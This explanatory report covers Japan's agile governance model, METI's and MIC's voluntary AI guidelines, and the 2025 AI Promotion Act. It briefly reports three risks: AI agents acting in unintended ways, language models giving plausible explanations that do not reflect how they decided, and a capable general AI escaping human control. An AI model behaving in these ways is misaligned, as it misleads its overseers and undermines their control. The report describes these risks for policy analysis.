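# METI's Governance Innovation reports and Japan's agile governance of AI

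## METI's case for rules that keep pace with technology, 2019–2022

Agile governance is a model of regulation that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out in three reports between 2020 and 2022. It is based on the view that digital technology now changes too quickly for governments to control it with fixed, detailed rules. Under the model, governments, companies and citizens repeatedly analyse risks, set goals, design systems to meet them, run and evaluate those systems, and revise both the systems and the goals. Japan later governed artificial intelligence (AI) through voluntary guidelines and then, in 2025, through the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties for companies. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

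Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularized the term in 2011 with a book of essays, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. METI made the same claim in its first report without using the term, writing that rules "cannot catch up with the speed of technological change". Proposals for closing the gap usually involve a trade-off between hard law, meaning binding rules that the state can normally enforce by orders or penalties, and soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that have no legal force of their own.

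The reports also draw on Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a human-centred society that closely joins digital and physical systems. Hunter-gatherer society was 1.0, and the information society of recent decades is 4.0. METI explained that in Society 4.0 a hospital stores an X-ray as data but a doctor still reads it, whereas in Society 5.0 sensors collect the data, AI interprets it, and a machine may act on the result without human involvement.

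### Why detailed rules fall behind

In June 2019, G20 ministers meeting in Japan used the term "governance innovation" in a declaration on the digital economy. METI set up a study group on the subject the same year, led by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa of the University of Tokyo. It published the group's first report, *Governance Innovation*, in July 2020.

The group began with four conditions that ordinary regulation depends on: society changes slowly, people collect the data, people make the decisions, and business stays inside national borders. Under these conditions, a legislature can write a code of conduct in advance, inspectors can check compliance once a year, and courts can punish violators. METI argued that all four conditions fail in Society 5.0.

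Yanagawa complained in his preface that Japan takes a long time to revise laws, possibly because its lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes. He also worried that Japanese regulation is organized by industry (the study group counted more than 240 laws for particular businesses or activities), while software cuts across industries. Companies know far more than officials about what their systems do, and a statute in ordinary language controls computer code only indirectly, through the company that translates it. Faster lawmaking would not solve these other problems, because a government that cannot see inside the software would still write bad rules. METI therefore turned to companies, which hold the information.

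The Volkswagen case, one of the group's own examples, illustrates a difficulty with that. Volkswagen fitted cars with a program that made emissions look lower during tests, and the authorities missed it for about six years. METI cited the case to show how hard it has become to supervise software from outside, but the company also had all the information and used it to cheat.

### Rules, compliance, monitoring and enforcement

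For rule-making, the group proposed goal-based regulation, in which the law states the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. METI reasoned that the aims of safety, privacy and fair competition stay much the same while the technology that serves or damages them keeps changing, so statutes should state the aims without specifying the technology. Officials can also demand more care from a company with great influence than from a small one under the same goal.

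Louis Kaplow's 1992 article "Rules versus Standards", which the report cites, showed that detailed rules cost more to write than open-ended norms but less to apply. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing when the same situation recurs often. When a technology changes every year, lawmakers bear the cost of writing a detailed rule but get little use out of it.

METI admitted three drawbacks. Officials gain discretion, so companies cannot easily tell what the law forbids; companies without expert staff struggle to show that they comply; and some companies will do too much while others do too little. To address these problems, the group added a middle layer of non-binding guidelines and technical standards. Companies, users, engineers, academics and lawyers would develop these together, while government would convene them and sometimes certify compliance. Japan already regulated electrical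 appliances and gas equipment in a similar way. The state no longer prescribes their size, shape and materials, but sets only the essential safety performance and refers manufacturers to industrial standards for the detail. The group warned that guidelines also fall behind technology, and that treating them as binding in practice would bring back the problem of outdated rules.

METI also wanted companies to comply *and* explain. Many corporate governance codes, including Japan's, instead use "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from a standard if it publicly gives its reasons. When the law sets only a broad goal, outsiders learn almost nothing from a bare statement of compliance, so each company should describe how its systems meet the goal and how it finds and controls risks. The proof required would range from a self-check to an external audit, depending on the stakes.

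METI argued that annual inspections and periodic reports miss whatever happens between them. Companies could monitor their own operations continuously through sensors and software, and regulators could draw on the same data, for example by connecting to a bank's systems instead of waiting for its reports. METI recognised that such constant state access could become surveillance. A year later, it reported that many Japanese companies ran separate, heavily customised computer systems in each department and could not combine the data that real-time monitoring needs.

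The design's approach to enforcement is its most unusual feature, because the group treated sanctions as incentives. Ordinary liability depends on identifying who was at fault. When a learning system causes an accident, it may be that nobody could have foreseen it, and a company that fears blame has a strong reason to hide the evidence. METI therefore suggested that Japan consider deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold back charges against a company that took precautions, reports the accident, cooperates with investigators and promises to improve the product. The size of a penalty would depend on the harm to society. Bad publicity and exclusion from public contracts could partly replace fines.

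In 2021 METI proposed fines tied to turnover, severe enough for companies to regard them as a threat. It also proposed large reductions or a full waiver for a company that detects its own wrongdoing, reports it, cooperates and prevents a repeat. This leniency gives companies a reason to come forward only if they fear the fines.

These changes would give government, companies and citizens new roles. Government would design incentives and bring the parties together instead of writing the rules alone. Companies would help write the rules and answer publicly for how they carry them out. METI described citizens under the old model as passive beneficiaries, and wanted them to become active evaluators who rate products, switch providers and take disputes to cheap online tribunals. Because citizens would need information and real alternatives to do this, the group also asked for disclosure duties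 and tougher competition rules.

### Gas plants and credit limits

METI illustrated its case with two Japanese statutes. One was the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, under which an ordinary plant must stop operating once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, according to METI, a plant can become "super-certified" if it uses technology such as networked sensors and real-time data and has an advanced risk management system. It may then run for up to eight years without stopping, though the operator must still carry out the inspections while it runs.

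The other example is consumer credit. The Instalment Sales Act set a uniform ceiling on what a card company could lend, based on criteria such as income and household size. Lenders can now estimate each customer's creditworthiness from purchase histories. On 3 March 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill to let them use such methods with the METI minister's approval. As METI described the scheme, officials first check the method and the company's internal controls. The company then regularly reports how many customers pay late, and the authorities can order improvements or withdraw the approval if its screening proves seriously inadequate.

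In both cases the old rule still binds everyone else, and a company can leave it only with the state's permission, so neither is deregulation in the usual sense. Both cases are also favorable to the theory, because a regulator can count accidents and late payments and so tell whether the new method does as well as the old one. Many of the goals that matter for AI cannot be measured this way, and METI itself later called the goals of Society 5.0 difficult to quantify. The gas scheme also predates the first report by three years, which makes it a precedent for the model rather than a test of it.

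### The double cycle

The second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, appeared in July 2021 and set out agile governance as a full model. METI borrowed the word "agile" from software development, where teams work in short rounds because they expect the requirements to change. In 2020 the group had treated the aims of law as nearly fixed. In the second report, it held that only the most abstract aims, happiness and liberty, remain fixed, and that what people mean by privacy or fair competition changes with technology. A system of governance must therefore be able to correct its goals as well as its methods, and the model has one loop for each.

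METI uses the example of an online marketplace to show how the loops fit together. In the outer loop, the operator first analyzes conditions and risks by studying the technology, the market and the regulations around it. The operator then sets goals, such as good matches between buyers and sellers, fair competition among sellers, privacy, and quick settlement of disputes.

The inner loop starts here. The operator designs a system to meet the goals, which includes organisational measures as well as software, such as automatic checks for illegal listings, a chief privacy officer, and a published account of what determines product rankings. The operator then runs and monitors the system, evaluates the results against the goals, and, where they fall short, improves the design and repeats the loop. The outer loop continues at the same time. If conditions have changed, for example through a new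 kind of fraud or a new privacy law, the operator asks whether the goals still fit. If they do not, it resets them and redesigns the system to meet the new ones.

Accountability joins the two loops. While the system runs, the operator tells the people it affects what its goals are, how its design serves those goals, what risks remain, how it has performed and where to seek redress. Their responses feed both the evaluation and the reassessment of risks. METI said that this duty to outsiders and the outer loop distinguish its model from "plan, do, check, act", the improvement routine that many companies already use. The duty matters because, without disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether a company had revised a goal or quietly dropped it.

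Lawmakers are supposed to follow the same cycle: identify a risk, legislate a goal, support it with standards, gather data, and revise. One tool is the regulatory sandbox, a limited trial in which a company tests a new technology or business model while officials learn whether the existing rules make sense. Japan opened its sandbox in 2018, and METI counted 13 approved projects by the end of November 2019. METI was vague about how quickly the cycle should repeat, even though the model is meant to solve a problem of speed. It noted that software teams take between a week and a month per cycle and that governance will generally take longer. The 2022 update calls for goals to be reviewed "periodically or as conditions require".

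Law is also only one of several layers of governance. Companies govern themselves, markets reward and punish, shared infrastructure such as payment systems imposes limits, and individuals vote, complain and write reviews. Someone must decide which layer handles which goal, a task METI called "governance of governance". In its standard example, law sets the level of protection, companies choose how to meet it, customers and communities judge the results, and government or a neutral body brings the parties together to build whatever they need to share. The mix depends on the level of risk. The group thought that law might contain even the detailed rules for nuclear power plants, but that the market alone would often do better for low-risk technology.

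Sorting technologies by risk takes foresight, though, and the case for agile governance began from the premise that foresight is limited. METI's reply was to apply the governance cycle to the sorting too, so that the parties can correct a wrong first guess. That is reasonable for delivery drones, but much less reassuring for a technology that could do great harm before the first correction.

### What the 2022 update added

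By the time METI issued its update in August 2022, agile governance had become official policy beyond the ministry. In December 2021 the cabinet had approved five "digital principles" for reforming regulation and administration, including agile governance. Readers of the earlier reports had also asked how to run the agile governance cycle in practice.

METI proposed a sequence of tasks. Before setting a goal, a company or ministry lists everyone with a stake in the new technology, works out the good and bad effects on each, and decides how to balance them. It then combines technical safeguards, rules and organisational changes. The parties agree how to assess the results, by what criteria and with how much outside checking. The update also proposed a shared store of accident data, from which others could learn about failures that a company might prefer to keep to itself. If providers had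 to carry insurance, for example, their insurers could collect and share the records.

The update devoted a chapter to incentives. For companies, METI treated regulation, sanctions and liability as one package for reform, alongside assessment by markets and practical tools. The chapter also covered incentives for government and citizens. Elsewhere in the update, METI stated the underlying principle that laws and sanctions should motivate people to take governance seriously, as well as command and forbid.

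### Binding goals, flexible standards

METI still saw a need for binding law. George Shishido, the law professor who served as the study group's vice chair, wrote in METI's first report that the group wanted goal-based laws to secure human rights, fairness and safety, not merely looser regulation. In 2021 METI described statutory goals as a minimum that every system under the regulation must meet. Several of its proposals would also require new binding laws. Deferred prosecution, for example, would require changes to Japan's criminal law and criminal procedure.

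The clearest working example is a statute on digital platforms that took effect in 2021. METI explained that the statute requires the platforms it covers to disclose their trading terms, set up their own procedures for fair dealing and submit a self-assessment. The minister reviews each self-assessment, consults business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. Disclosure is mandatory, but platforms have considerable freedom in how they achieve fairness.

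Some passages point the other way. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor in the group, predicted in METI's second report that soft law would overtake hard law as the main means of enforcement and of protecting rights, though he insisted that hard law and the courts would remain important. The model also allows low-risk fields to have no specific law. In higher-risk fields, a statute sets the goal and guidelines explain how to meet it. Guidelines alone, such as those METI wrote for companies that use AI, are only half of the design unless another law sets the goal.

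### Objections

A company wants to know before it acts whether its plan is legal, and it cannot learn this from a broad goal. METI accepted that constantly revising goals and procedures makes it harder to rely on hard law and judicial scrutiny in the traditional way. It proposed more guidance, with regulators publishing the policies behind their goals and prosecutors publishing how they use their discretion. METI also listed among its existing tools Japan's "grey zone" procedure, through which a company can ask in advance whether a regulation applies to its business. These measures help small companies most, but they work by turning the goal back into something close to a rule. The more heavily companies rely on a guideline, the more reluctant officials will be to change it, so greater certainty still means slower change. Under this design, the people who write the guidelines, rather than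 parliament, choose between certainty and speed.

This approach raises a question about democracy, because parliament would vote on the goal but standards committees and companies would later decide what counts as safe enough or fair enough. METI acknowledged that rules made by companies do not pass through a democratic process as laws do. It looked to disclosure and wider participation to compensate, and the later reports added public deliberation and online forums such as Decidim, a platform that the city of Kakogawa introduced in 2020. METI also set a useful limit on fast revision. It held that constitutional values develop slowly, through long deliberation, and that quick revision should apply to how people put those values into practice. Wider participation was more of a hope, since in the same update the ministry judged that public comments and requests for official documents had had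 too little effect on administration.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies would be writing their own rules. METI conceded the conflict of interest and proposed that users and experts take part in the drafting, and that outside auditors, competitors and courts also act as checks on companies. In 2021 it also proposed rewarding whistleblowers in some fields. METI suggested sparing companies from liability for harms that nobody could have calculated, if they had properly accounted for their systems. It admitted that this might at first invite carelessness and regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, but expected these problems to be resolved with experience.

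All of those checks need outsiders who understand the systems, but the group started from the premise that outsiders mostly do not. Participation in the group itself was also narrow. The 13 members behind the first report were seven academics and six people from companies, law firms and an audit firm, with nobody from a consumer organisation. METI's update cites the former Facebook employee who in 2021 accused the company of putting profit ahead of addressing harms that its own research had found. By that account, the company had the information that the model expects companies to have, and the public learned of it because an employee disclosed it.

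## Voluntary AI guidelines for companies, 2021–2026

METI began applying its model to AI before it had finished the second Governance Innovation report. It asked an expert group whether Japan needed binding rules for AI across all industries, and published the group's answer in July 2021 as *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*. The group judged such rules "unnecessary at the moment" and recommended voluntary guidelines instead.

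### Why METI decided against a general AI law

The group compared instruments that would cover AI in every industry (non-binding guidelines, binding regulation and international standards) with narrower rules for a single use, a single industry or the government's own AI. It also looked at the law the European Commission had proposed that April. Under that proposal, providers of high-risk systems would have to assess them before sale, keep documents for the authorities and report serious incidents, or face penalties.

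The group thought Japan already had its goals in the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government had adopted in 2019. These are seven broad principles that include privacy, security and fairness. Companies did not know how to apply them in their daily work. Members of one industry group had tried to write them into in-house rules and found that they needed practical guidelines between the principles and the rules.

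The group feared that binding rules would slow innovation and catch uses that nobody meant to regulate. A phone's owner, for example, knows about its facial recognition and can switch it off, but people watched by street cameras have no such choice. The group therefore wanted any future binding rule to target a use instead of a technology, and to account for benefits as well as risks. It preferred to leave cars and health care to the authorities that already regulate them.

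METI's evidence was weaker than its argument. It relied on industry opinion and on efforts to teach consumers about AI through a government handbook. Much of the industry opinion came from comments that companies and trade associations had sent to the European Commission in 2020. None favoured binding rules for all AI, but many accepted regulation of high-risk uses in principle, provided that the scope was narrow. The comments therefore support rejecting a law for all AI much more strongly than rejecting one for high-risk uses. As for consumers, METI cited a European survey in which 43% felt that they did not get enough information about AI, and it conceded that education would not help unless companies supplied that information.

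METI also admitted that companies might have too little incentive to use voluntary guidelines. It suggested possibly giving extra points in government tenders to companies that respect the AI principles. Some companies worried instead that customers and officials would treat the guidelines as compulsory. Both could be right, since some suppliers have large customers who ask about the guidelines and others have customers who never mention them. The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) described a meeting in its *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021) where participants said that AI vendors had been unable to convince clients that risk assessment was necessary, and that clients were not asking for it.

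### The cycle as a list of tasks

METI issued the *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2021), known as the AI Governance Guidelines, on the same day as the expert group's report. It revised them in Version 1.1 (2022), dated 28 January. The guidelines turn the double cycle of agile governance into 21 "action targets" for companies that develop or operate AI or supply data for it.

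A company starts by studying the possible harms of its AI, public attitudes to it, and its own experience with the technology. It then considers setting goals, and may adopt the Social Principles as those goals. Next it builds a management system, trains its staff, agrees with business partners who will handle which risks, and plans for accidents. It keeps records of how the system runs, and people who did not design or operate the management system check that it works. Finally, the company returns to the risk analysis and considers whether its goals are still appropriate.

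Several targets let a company opt out if it is ready to explain why. It may set no goals if the likely harm is minor, or leave AI governance out of its public disclosures. This is close to "comply or explain", although METI had argued a year earlier for "comply *and* explain".

METI illustrated the targets with hypothetical companies. One buys its AI from a contractor and sees no need to assess its own expertise. When customers complain, it discovers that its staff understand too little to discuss the problem with the developer. METI left companies free to adopt, change or ignore such examples.

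The main tool is gap analysis, in which a company compares an AI system with the company's own goals and judges whether the harm from any shortfall is acceptable, given its severity, scope and frequency. Someone from outside the project should take part. If the harm is unacceptable, the company reconsiders how it develops or operates the system. METI supplied a long list of sample questions, such as whether the developer has anticipated misuse and whether an operator can return to a process without AI when something goes wrong. It also warned companies against stopping a project merely because they found a gap.

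### An invented example: screening loans

The lender and all the figures in this example are invented. The lender builds a model to screen applications for small personal loans. Its staff look for past incidents and find reports that similar models rejected women more often than men with equally good repayment records. The lender therefore sets a goal that, among people who repaid earlier loans, the model should approve men and women at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart.

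The lender tests the model on 2,000 repaid loans, half of them to men and half to women. The model approves 900 of the men (90%) and 780 of the women (78%), a gap of 12 percentage points, which is 7 above the goal's limit. The engineers then vary one input at a time, a check that METI suggests, and find that the model gives lower scores to anyone with a break in employment, which more of the women have had. At a review meeting, participants including staff from outside the project judge the harm unacceptable. The engineers replace unbroken employment with current income and payment history, retrain the model and test it on a new sample of the same size. It now approves 890 men and 850 women, a gap of 4 points, and the lender puts it into service.

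A year later the lender starts offering loans to part-time workers. Because conditions have changed, it repeats the risk analysis and finds a 9-point gap between full-time and part-time workers who repay, which the original goal did not cover. It adds a 5-point limit for this gap and tightens the limit between men and women to 3 points, since it has learned that a small gap is achievable. The model no longer meets the goal, so the engineers resume work on it.

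The lender chose the 5-point limit itself. METI suggests that developers pick an index of fairness where possible and assess what range society would accept, but it sets no figure. With a limit of 15 points, the lender's first model would have passed. The independent check does not solve this, because the checker may be an employee and asks whether the management system serves the company's own goals. The test also leaves out creditworthy people whom the lender refused in the past, since they have no repaid loans to count.

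### One set of guidelines for business

By 2024 a company looking for official advice on AI had to consult three documents. The communications ministry, MIC, had drafted guidelines for AI research and development in 2017 and in 2019 had published others for the use of AI, and METI had added its own. In April 2024 the two ministries merged all three into the AI Guidelines for Business. The main text explains the aims and what companies should do, and a much longer annex explains how. The new guidelines keep METI's cycle and action targets.

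Ten principles apply to every company: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. The ministries divide the work among developers, who build models; providers, who turn them into products and services; and business users. On fairness, MIC and METI's summary of the latest revision, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), says developers should look for bias in the training data and the model's algorithms. Providers should check how they have assembled the service and the data it draws on, and business users should watch for bias in the data and prompts they enter. If the hypothetical lender had bought its model from a software company, it could no longer fix the employment problem alone, and the two companies would need to share test results.

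The ministries expect more of companies that handle advanced AI, chiefly the most capable general-purpose and generative models. These expectations come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Under the code, developers should test models for serious risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft.

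The code is voluntary too. According to MIC's progress report *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), the Friends Group of supporting countries and regions had 65 members by March 2026. Only 25 organisations had joined the reporting framework, through which developers publicly describe how they apply the code.

### Revisions and the version now in force

Version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business came out on 19 April 2024. The ministries issued an interim update, Version 1.01, on 22 November, according to the AI vendor TIMEWELL. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025 and included a table that divided AI risks into technical and social risks.

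The current text is Version 1.2, which the ministries published on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026). Its largest addition covers AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots that move on their own. MIC and METI define AI agents as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a particular goal. The ministries added the risk that both kinds of system will do things nobody intended, and advised companies to build in human judgment and give agents only the permissions they need. They also warned that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it produces a plausible explanation rather than showing how it reached the decision.

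Under another change, a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result now counts as both developer and provider. The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because technical features alone do not determine whether an output is discriminatory. They prepared a beginner's guide and a chatbot to help companies find the relevant passages.

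These revisions are easier to make than amendments to a statute, but not especially quick. For the 2025 financial year, the ministries skipped the interim update and saved all their changes for March. They limited "agentic AI" to a footnote and a brief mention of greater risk, and planned to add a definition and specific risks in a later year.

### An expert review behind closed doors

In August 2026 the ministries set up a working group of nine experts to revise the list of AI risks. MIC had concluded that Version 1.2 covered agents and physical AI only in basic terms, as unsystematic additions to older material. The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, and moved from a draft list of risks to a scheme for classifying them. The ministries aim to publish the next version in late March 2027.

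The news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) that the secretariat did not publish its explanatory papers for any of the working group's three meetings. METI, MIC and Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that evaluates the safety of AI models, jointly run the secretariat. The published minutes note that members held a discussion but not what anyone said. MIC also allowed only members of its main AI panel to see the working group's report to that panel.

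The group's charter requires openness by default, except to protect someone's interests or where the chair or the person submitting a paper considers secrecy necessary. The web page with the minutes gives no reason for using these exceptions. Officials may want experts to discuss rough drafts freely, and the final list will be public. Until then, outsiders cannot tell which risks the group has considered and dropped, or who wanted them dropped. That falls short of the disclosure expected under METI's own model. METI has worked more openly on the same subject before, releasing an interim version of its AI governance report for public comment in 2021.

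### How many companies use the guidelines

Evidence on companies' awareness and use of the AI Guidelines for Business is limited. The ministries' main source is an online survey from October and November 2025, in which 81% of respondents said their departments knew of the guidelines and 46% said they had used them in their work on AI governance. Both figures were lower a year earlier, when awareness was 79%.

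MIC surveyed only companies belonging to five industry bodies, including JDLA and the AI Governance Association, and these companies are far more likely than a typical Japanese business to have heard of the guidelines. The 2024 survey received 80 replies, which would give a margin of error of about 9 points even for a random sample, so the two-point rise in awareness is too small to show a real change. The reported increase in use is also doubtful evidence of a trend, because the 2024 survey covered only three of the five bodies and left out the AI Governance Association.

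Some companies that reported using the guidelines wrote or updated internal rules, while others only circulated the guidelines as a reference. The survey did not measure whether any company's AI became safer or fairer.

Companies and experts complained to MIC that the guidelines were too long, hard to search and vague about what to do first, especially for small businesses. One wrote that the guidelines depend on goodwill and that companies that follow them should get some benefit. METI had identified the same weakness in 2021. In 2026 the ministries proposed measures including explanatory videos, a version for mobile phones and an award for good practice. These are mild incentives for a company that sees no commercial reason to change.

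### How voluntary guidelines can still bind

A contract can turn a recommendation into an obligation. If a bank's contract requires its software supplier to follow the guidelines, the bank can sue when the supplier does not. METI had hoped that companies would use the guidelines this way, as a benchmark of trust, and the annex to the AI Guidelines for Business includes advice on contracts. One hypothetical developer in METI's earlier guidelines notices a danger in its customer's plans only near the end of a project and has to pay part of the cost of the redesign. After that, it goes through the gap analysis with customers early, for commercial reasons and without a regulator's involvement.

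The state has similar power as a customer. The Digital Agency, which leads the government's own digital reform, published a guideline for buying and using generative AI in May 2025. The agency's proposed revision, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), covers check sheets for procurement and contracts. Officials can use such sheets to make safeguards a condition of sale. This is a stronger incentive than the bonus points of 2021, but only for companies that want government work.

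Voluntary guidelines may also influence negligence claims. Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, a person who negligently infringes someone's rights must pay compensation, and a court has to decide what care the defendant should have taken. A claimant could cite the guidelines to show that the danger was foreseeable and that a standard precaution existed. The hypothetical lender would struggle to claim it didn't know its data might be biased when two ministries had told developers to check for bias. This argument follows from general negligence law, and little case law on AI exists to test it. The guidelines also offer no safe harbour. METI warned in 2022 that a company could follow its guidelines and still break the law.

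Existing statutes still apply whether or not a company follows the guidelines. A lender must obey personal data law, and a card company still needs official approval for its own credit model. Regulators can add detail for their own industries. According to JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*, the Financial Services Agency has suggested that standards for validating AI models and transparency requirements for AI-driven decisions may be advisable. Sector law works best when a system has one recognisable use, such as lending or driving. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and screen loan applicants, so each regulator deals only with the uses in its own field, and none has clear responsibility for the model itself.

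## The AI Promotion Act of 2025

In 2021, METI's experts decided that Japan did not need binding rules for AI across all industries. Generative AI led the government to reconsider. Japan Up Close (2024) attributed this change to worldwide concern about the technology's risks and to complaints at home that Japanese law allowed technology companies to infringe copyright on a large scale.

### From rules for frontier models to a promotion law

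The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had a project team on AI, led by the legislator Masaki Taira. In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor from its working group drafted a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". The Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) describes the draft as a private proposal aimed at "frontier AI models" (particularly powerful generative AI). The drafters argued in their slides that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards regulating such models by law. The same month, Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* described plans for preliminary rules, including penalties, for developers such as OpenAI.

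The party's own position was milder. Its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), published in April, kept voluntary risk assessment as the basis of Japanese policy and asked for a "minimum necessary legal framework" only for models with extremely high risks. In the subtitle, the party promised to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. In May, a Cabinet Office discussion paper still had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

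The government then set up a study group under the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo. It met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025 and heard from 15 companies, experts and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its 14 members included a representative of a consumer advisers' association, which METI's first Governance Innovation group had lacked. Two members had helped draft the frontier-model proposal.

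In its interim report of 4 February 2025, the group recommended a law that would give the government a central AI body, a national strategy and a basis for investigating problems. It would limit regulation to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily. The group left open the possibility of rules for advanced models, but said the criteria for choosing which models to regulate needed more thought. It noted that other countries used computing power or user numbers, but developers were now building capable models without great scale. It left weapons and cyberattack risks to the ministries responsible for security.

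The public had four weeks to comment on the draft report. The secretariat counted 4,557 comments from 1,868 individuals and 38 organisations by the 23 January deadline. That month the Cabinet Office was already explaining a draft bill, article by article, to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's bills. The comments came too late to influence the basic design much. When the group presented its final text, Taira, by then digital minister, told the meeting that the "AI-friendly" policy would not waver, according to Cabinet Office minutes.

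### Low use, public anxiety and existing law

The government's summary of the bill began with evidence that Japan was behind on AI. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Among companies, 47% used it at work, compared with about 85% in both other countries. Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion compared with $67 billion in the United States.

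The second reason was public anxiety about AI. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought that current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% thought that AI needed regulation. In its drafting memo, the Cabinet Office cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more worry. It concluded that Japan had to relieve public anxiety to increase AI use. The poll fits that explanation, but it would also fit if trying AI made people less anxious. In that case, free trials would increase use more than safeguards would. The 77% figure also gives little support to this law, which sets no safety requirements for any company's AI.

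The third reason was existing law. The study group listed the harms that AI might cause beside the statutes that already dealt with them. For example, product liability and vehicle safety law covered a malfunctioning self-driving car, and criminal law covered computer viruses written with AI. Police had already used such laws in cases involving AI-made viruses and fraud. But the group listed only the basic law on suicide prevention for people who become absorbed in conversations with AI and kill themselves, and it wrote "none" for a highly capable general AI that escapes human control.

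The group accepted that penalties make a rule more effective. But it worried that lawmakers would need time to define the conduct precisely, and that Japanese companies, which it considered unusually careful to obey the law, would abandon useful projects to stay safe. It also thought that a statutory duty would influence these companies even without a penalty. If they are that careful, a duty without a penalty may be enough. But neither claim covers foreign companies, which the group noted supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan.

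The cabinet submitted the bill to the lower house on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* entry. The upper house passed it on 28 May with votes from the governing parties and three opposition parties, as The Japan News reported in *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the Strategic Headquarters took effect on 1 September.

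### What the articles require

The official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI. Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep its own capacity to develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive, plan policy from basic research through to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. Article 3 also calls for transparency and other safeguards because improper development or use could lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.

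Article 7 applies to businesses that develop, provide or use AI, or intend to. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the second duty as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but in the official translation that wording applies only to research institutes and citizens. The Cabinet Office chose the stronger wording for businesses because they bring AI from research into use in society.

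Under Article 13, the state issues guidelines that follow the purpose of international norms, chiefly those of the Hiroshima AI Process. The Cabinet Office reasoned that non-binding guidelines would be enough, since the international norms do not require countries to compel compliance. Under Article 16, which deals with harm, the state gathers information on AI trends, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, considers countermeasures, and gives guidance and advice. Other articles commit the state to shared computing facilities and data, training, and public education.

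Article 18 requires a Basic Plan, which the cabinet must approve and the prime minister must publish. The cabinet can change it by the same procedure, without going back to parliament. Articles 19 to 28 create the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters to draft the plan and coordinate policy. The prime minister chairs it, and all other ministers are members. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies, and when particularly necessary it may ask anyone else for help.

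A review clause in the supplementary provisions requires the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no date for this review. The Cabinet Office described it as a way to respond to risks that had not yet appeared, possibly through new legislation.

The Act is an ordinary statute that binds the state to produce a plan, issue guidelines and study harmful cases, so calling it "non-binding" is only partly accurate. Businesses also have a legal duty to cooperate, but the Act does not define cooperation and imposes no consequences for failing to cooperate. It contains no fines and no power to order product changes, search offices or compel companies to hand over records. Guidelines issued under Article 13 remain voluntary.

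### A harmful case under Article 16

Suppose a company offers a photo-editing app, and users turn pictures of their colleagues into sexual images and post them online.

Officials can ask the company how the app works, how many complaints it has received and whether it blocks such requests. Under Article 7 the company must cooperate. If it gives an incomplete answer, officials can ask again, but they cannot seize its records or fine it. They can still study the case using complaints from victims and tests of the app. If they conclude that a simple filter would have stopped most of the images, they can advise the company to install one, recommend the same filter to its competitors and warn the public. They can also propose changes to other laws, but they cannot order the company to install the filter or take the app offline.

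It is less clear whether officials could publish the company's name. The Japan News reported that the Act authorises the government to disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous purposes. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, but it allows the state to "provide information" and take "other necessary measures", which the Cabinet Office expected to include public warnings. The government could reasonably argue that a warning about a dangerous app has to identify it, though a company that disputed the findings would have grounds to object.

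The users could face much more serious consequences under other laws. The study group's list for deepfakes includes the crimes of defamation and distributing obscene material, civil claims for damages, and a statute on online platforms that covers content infringing people's rights. In an earlier case involving celebrities' faces in sexual videos, the offences were defamation and copyright infringement. These laws work best against the person who made or posted an image. The company's liability would depend on what it knew and how far it took part, and a victim would probably have to prove both in court. Under Article 16, officials could examine the app's design directly but could not require the company to change it.

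### What parliament asked for

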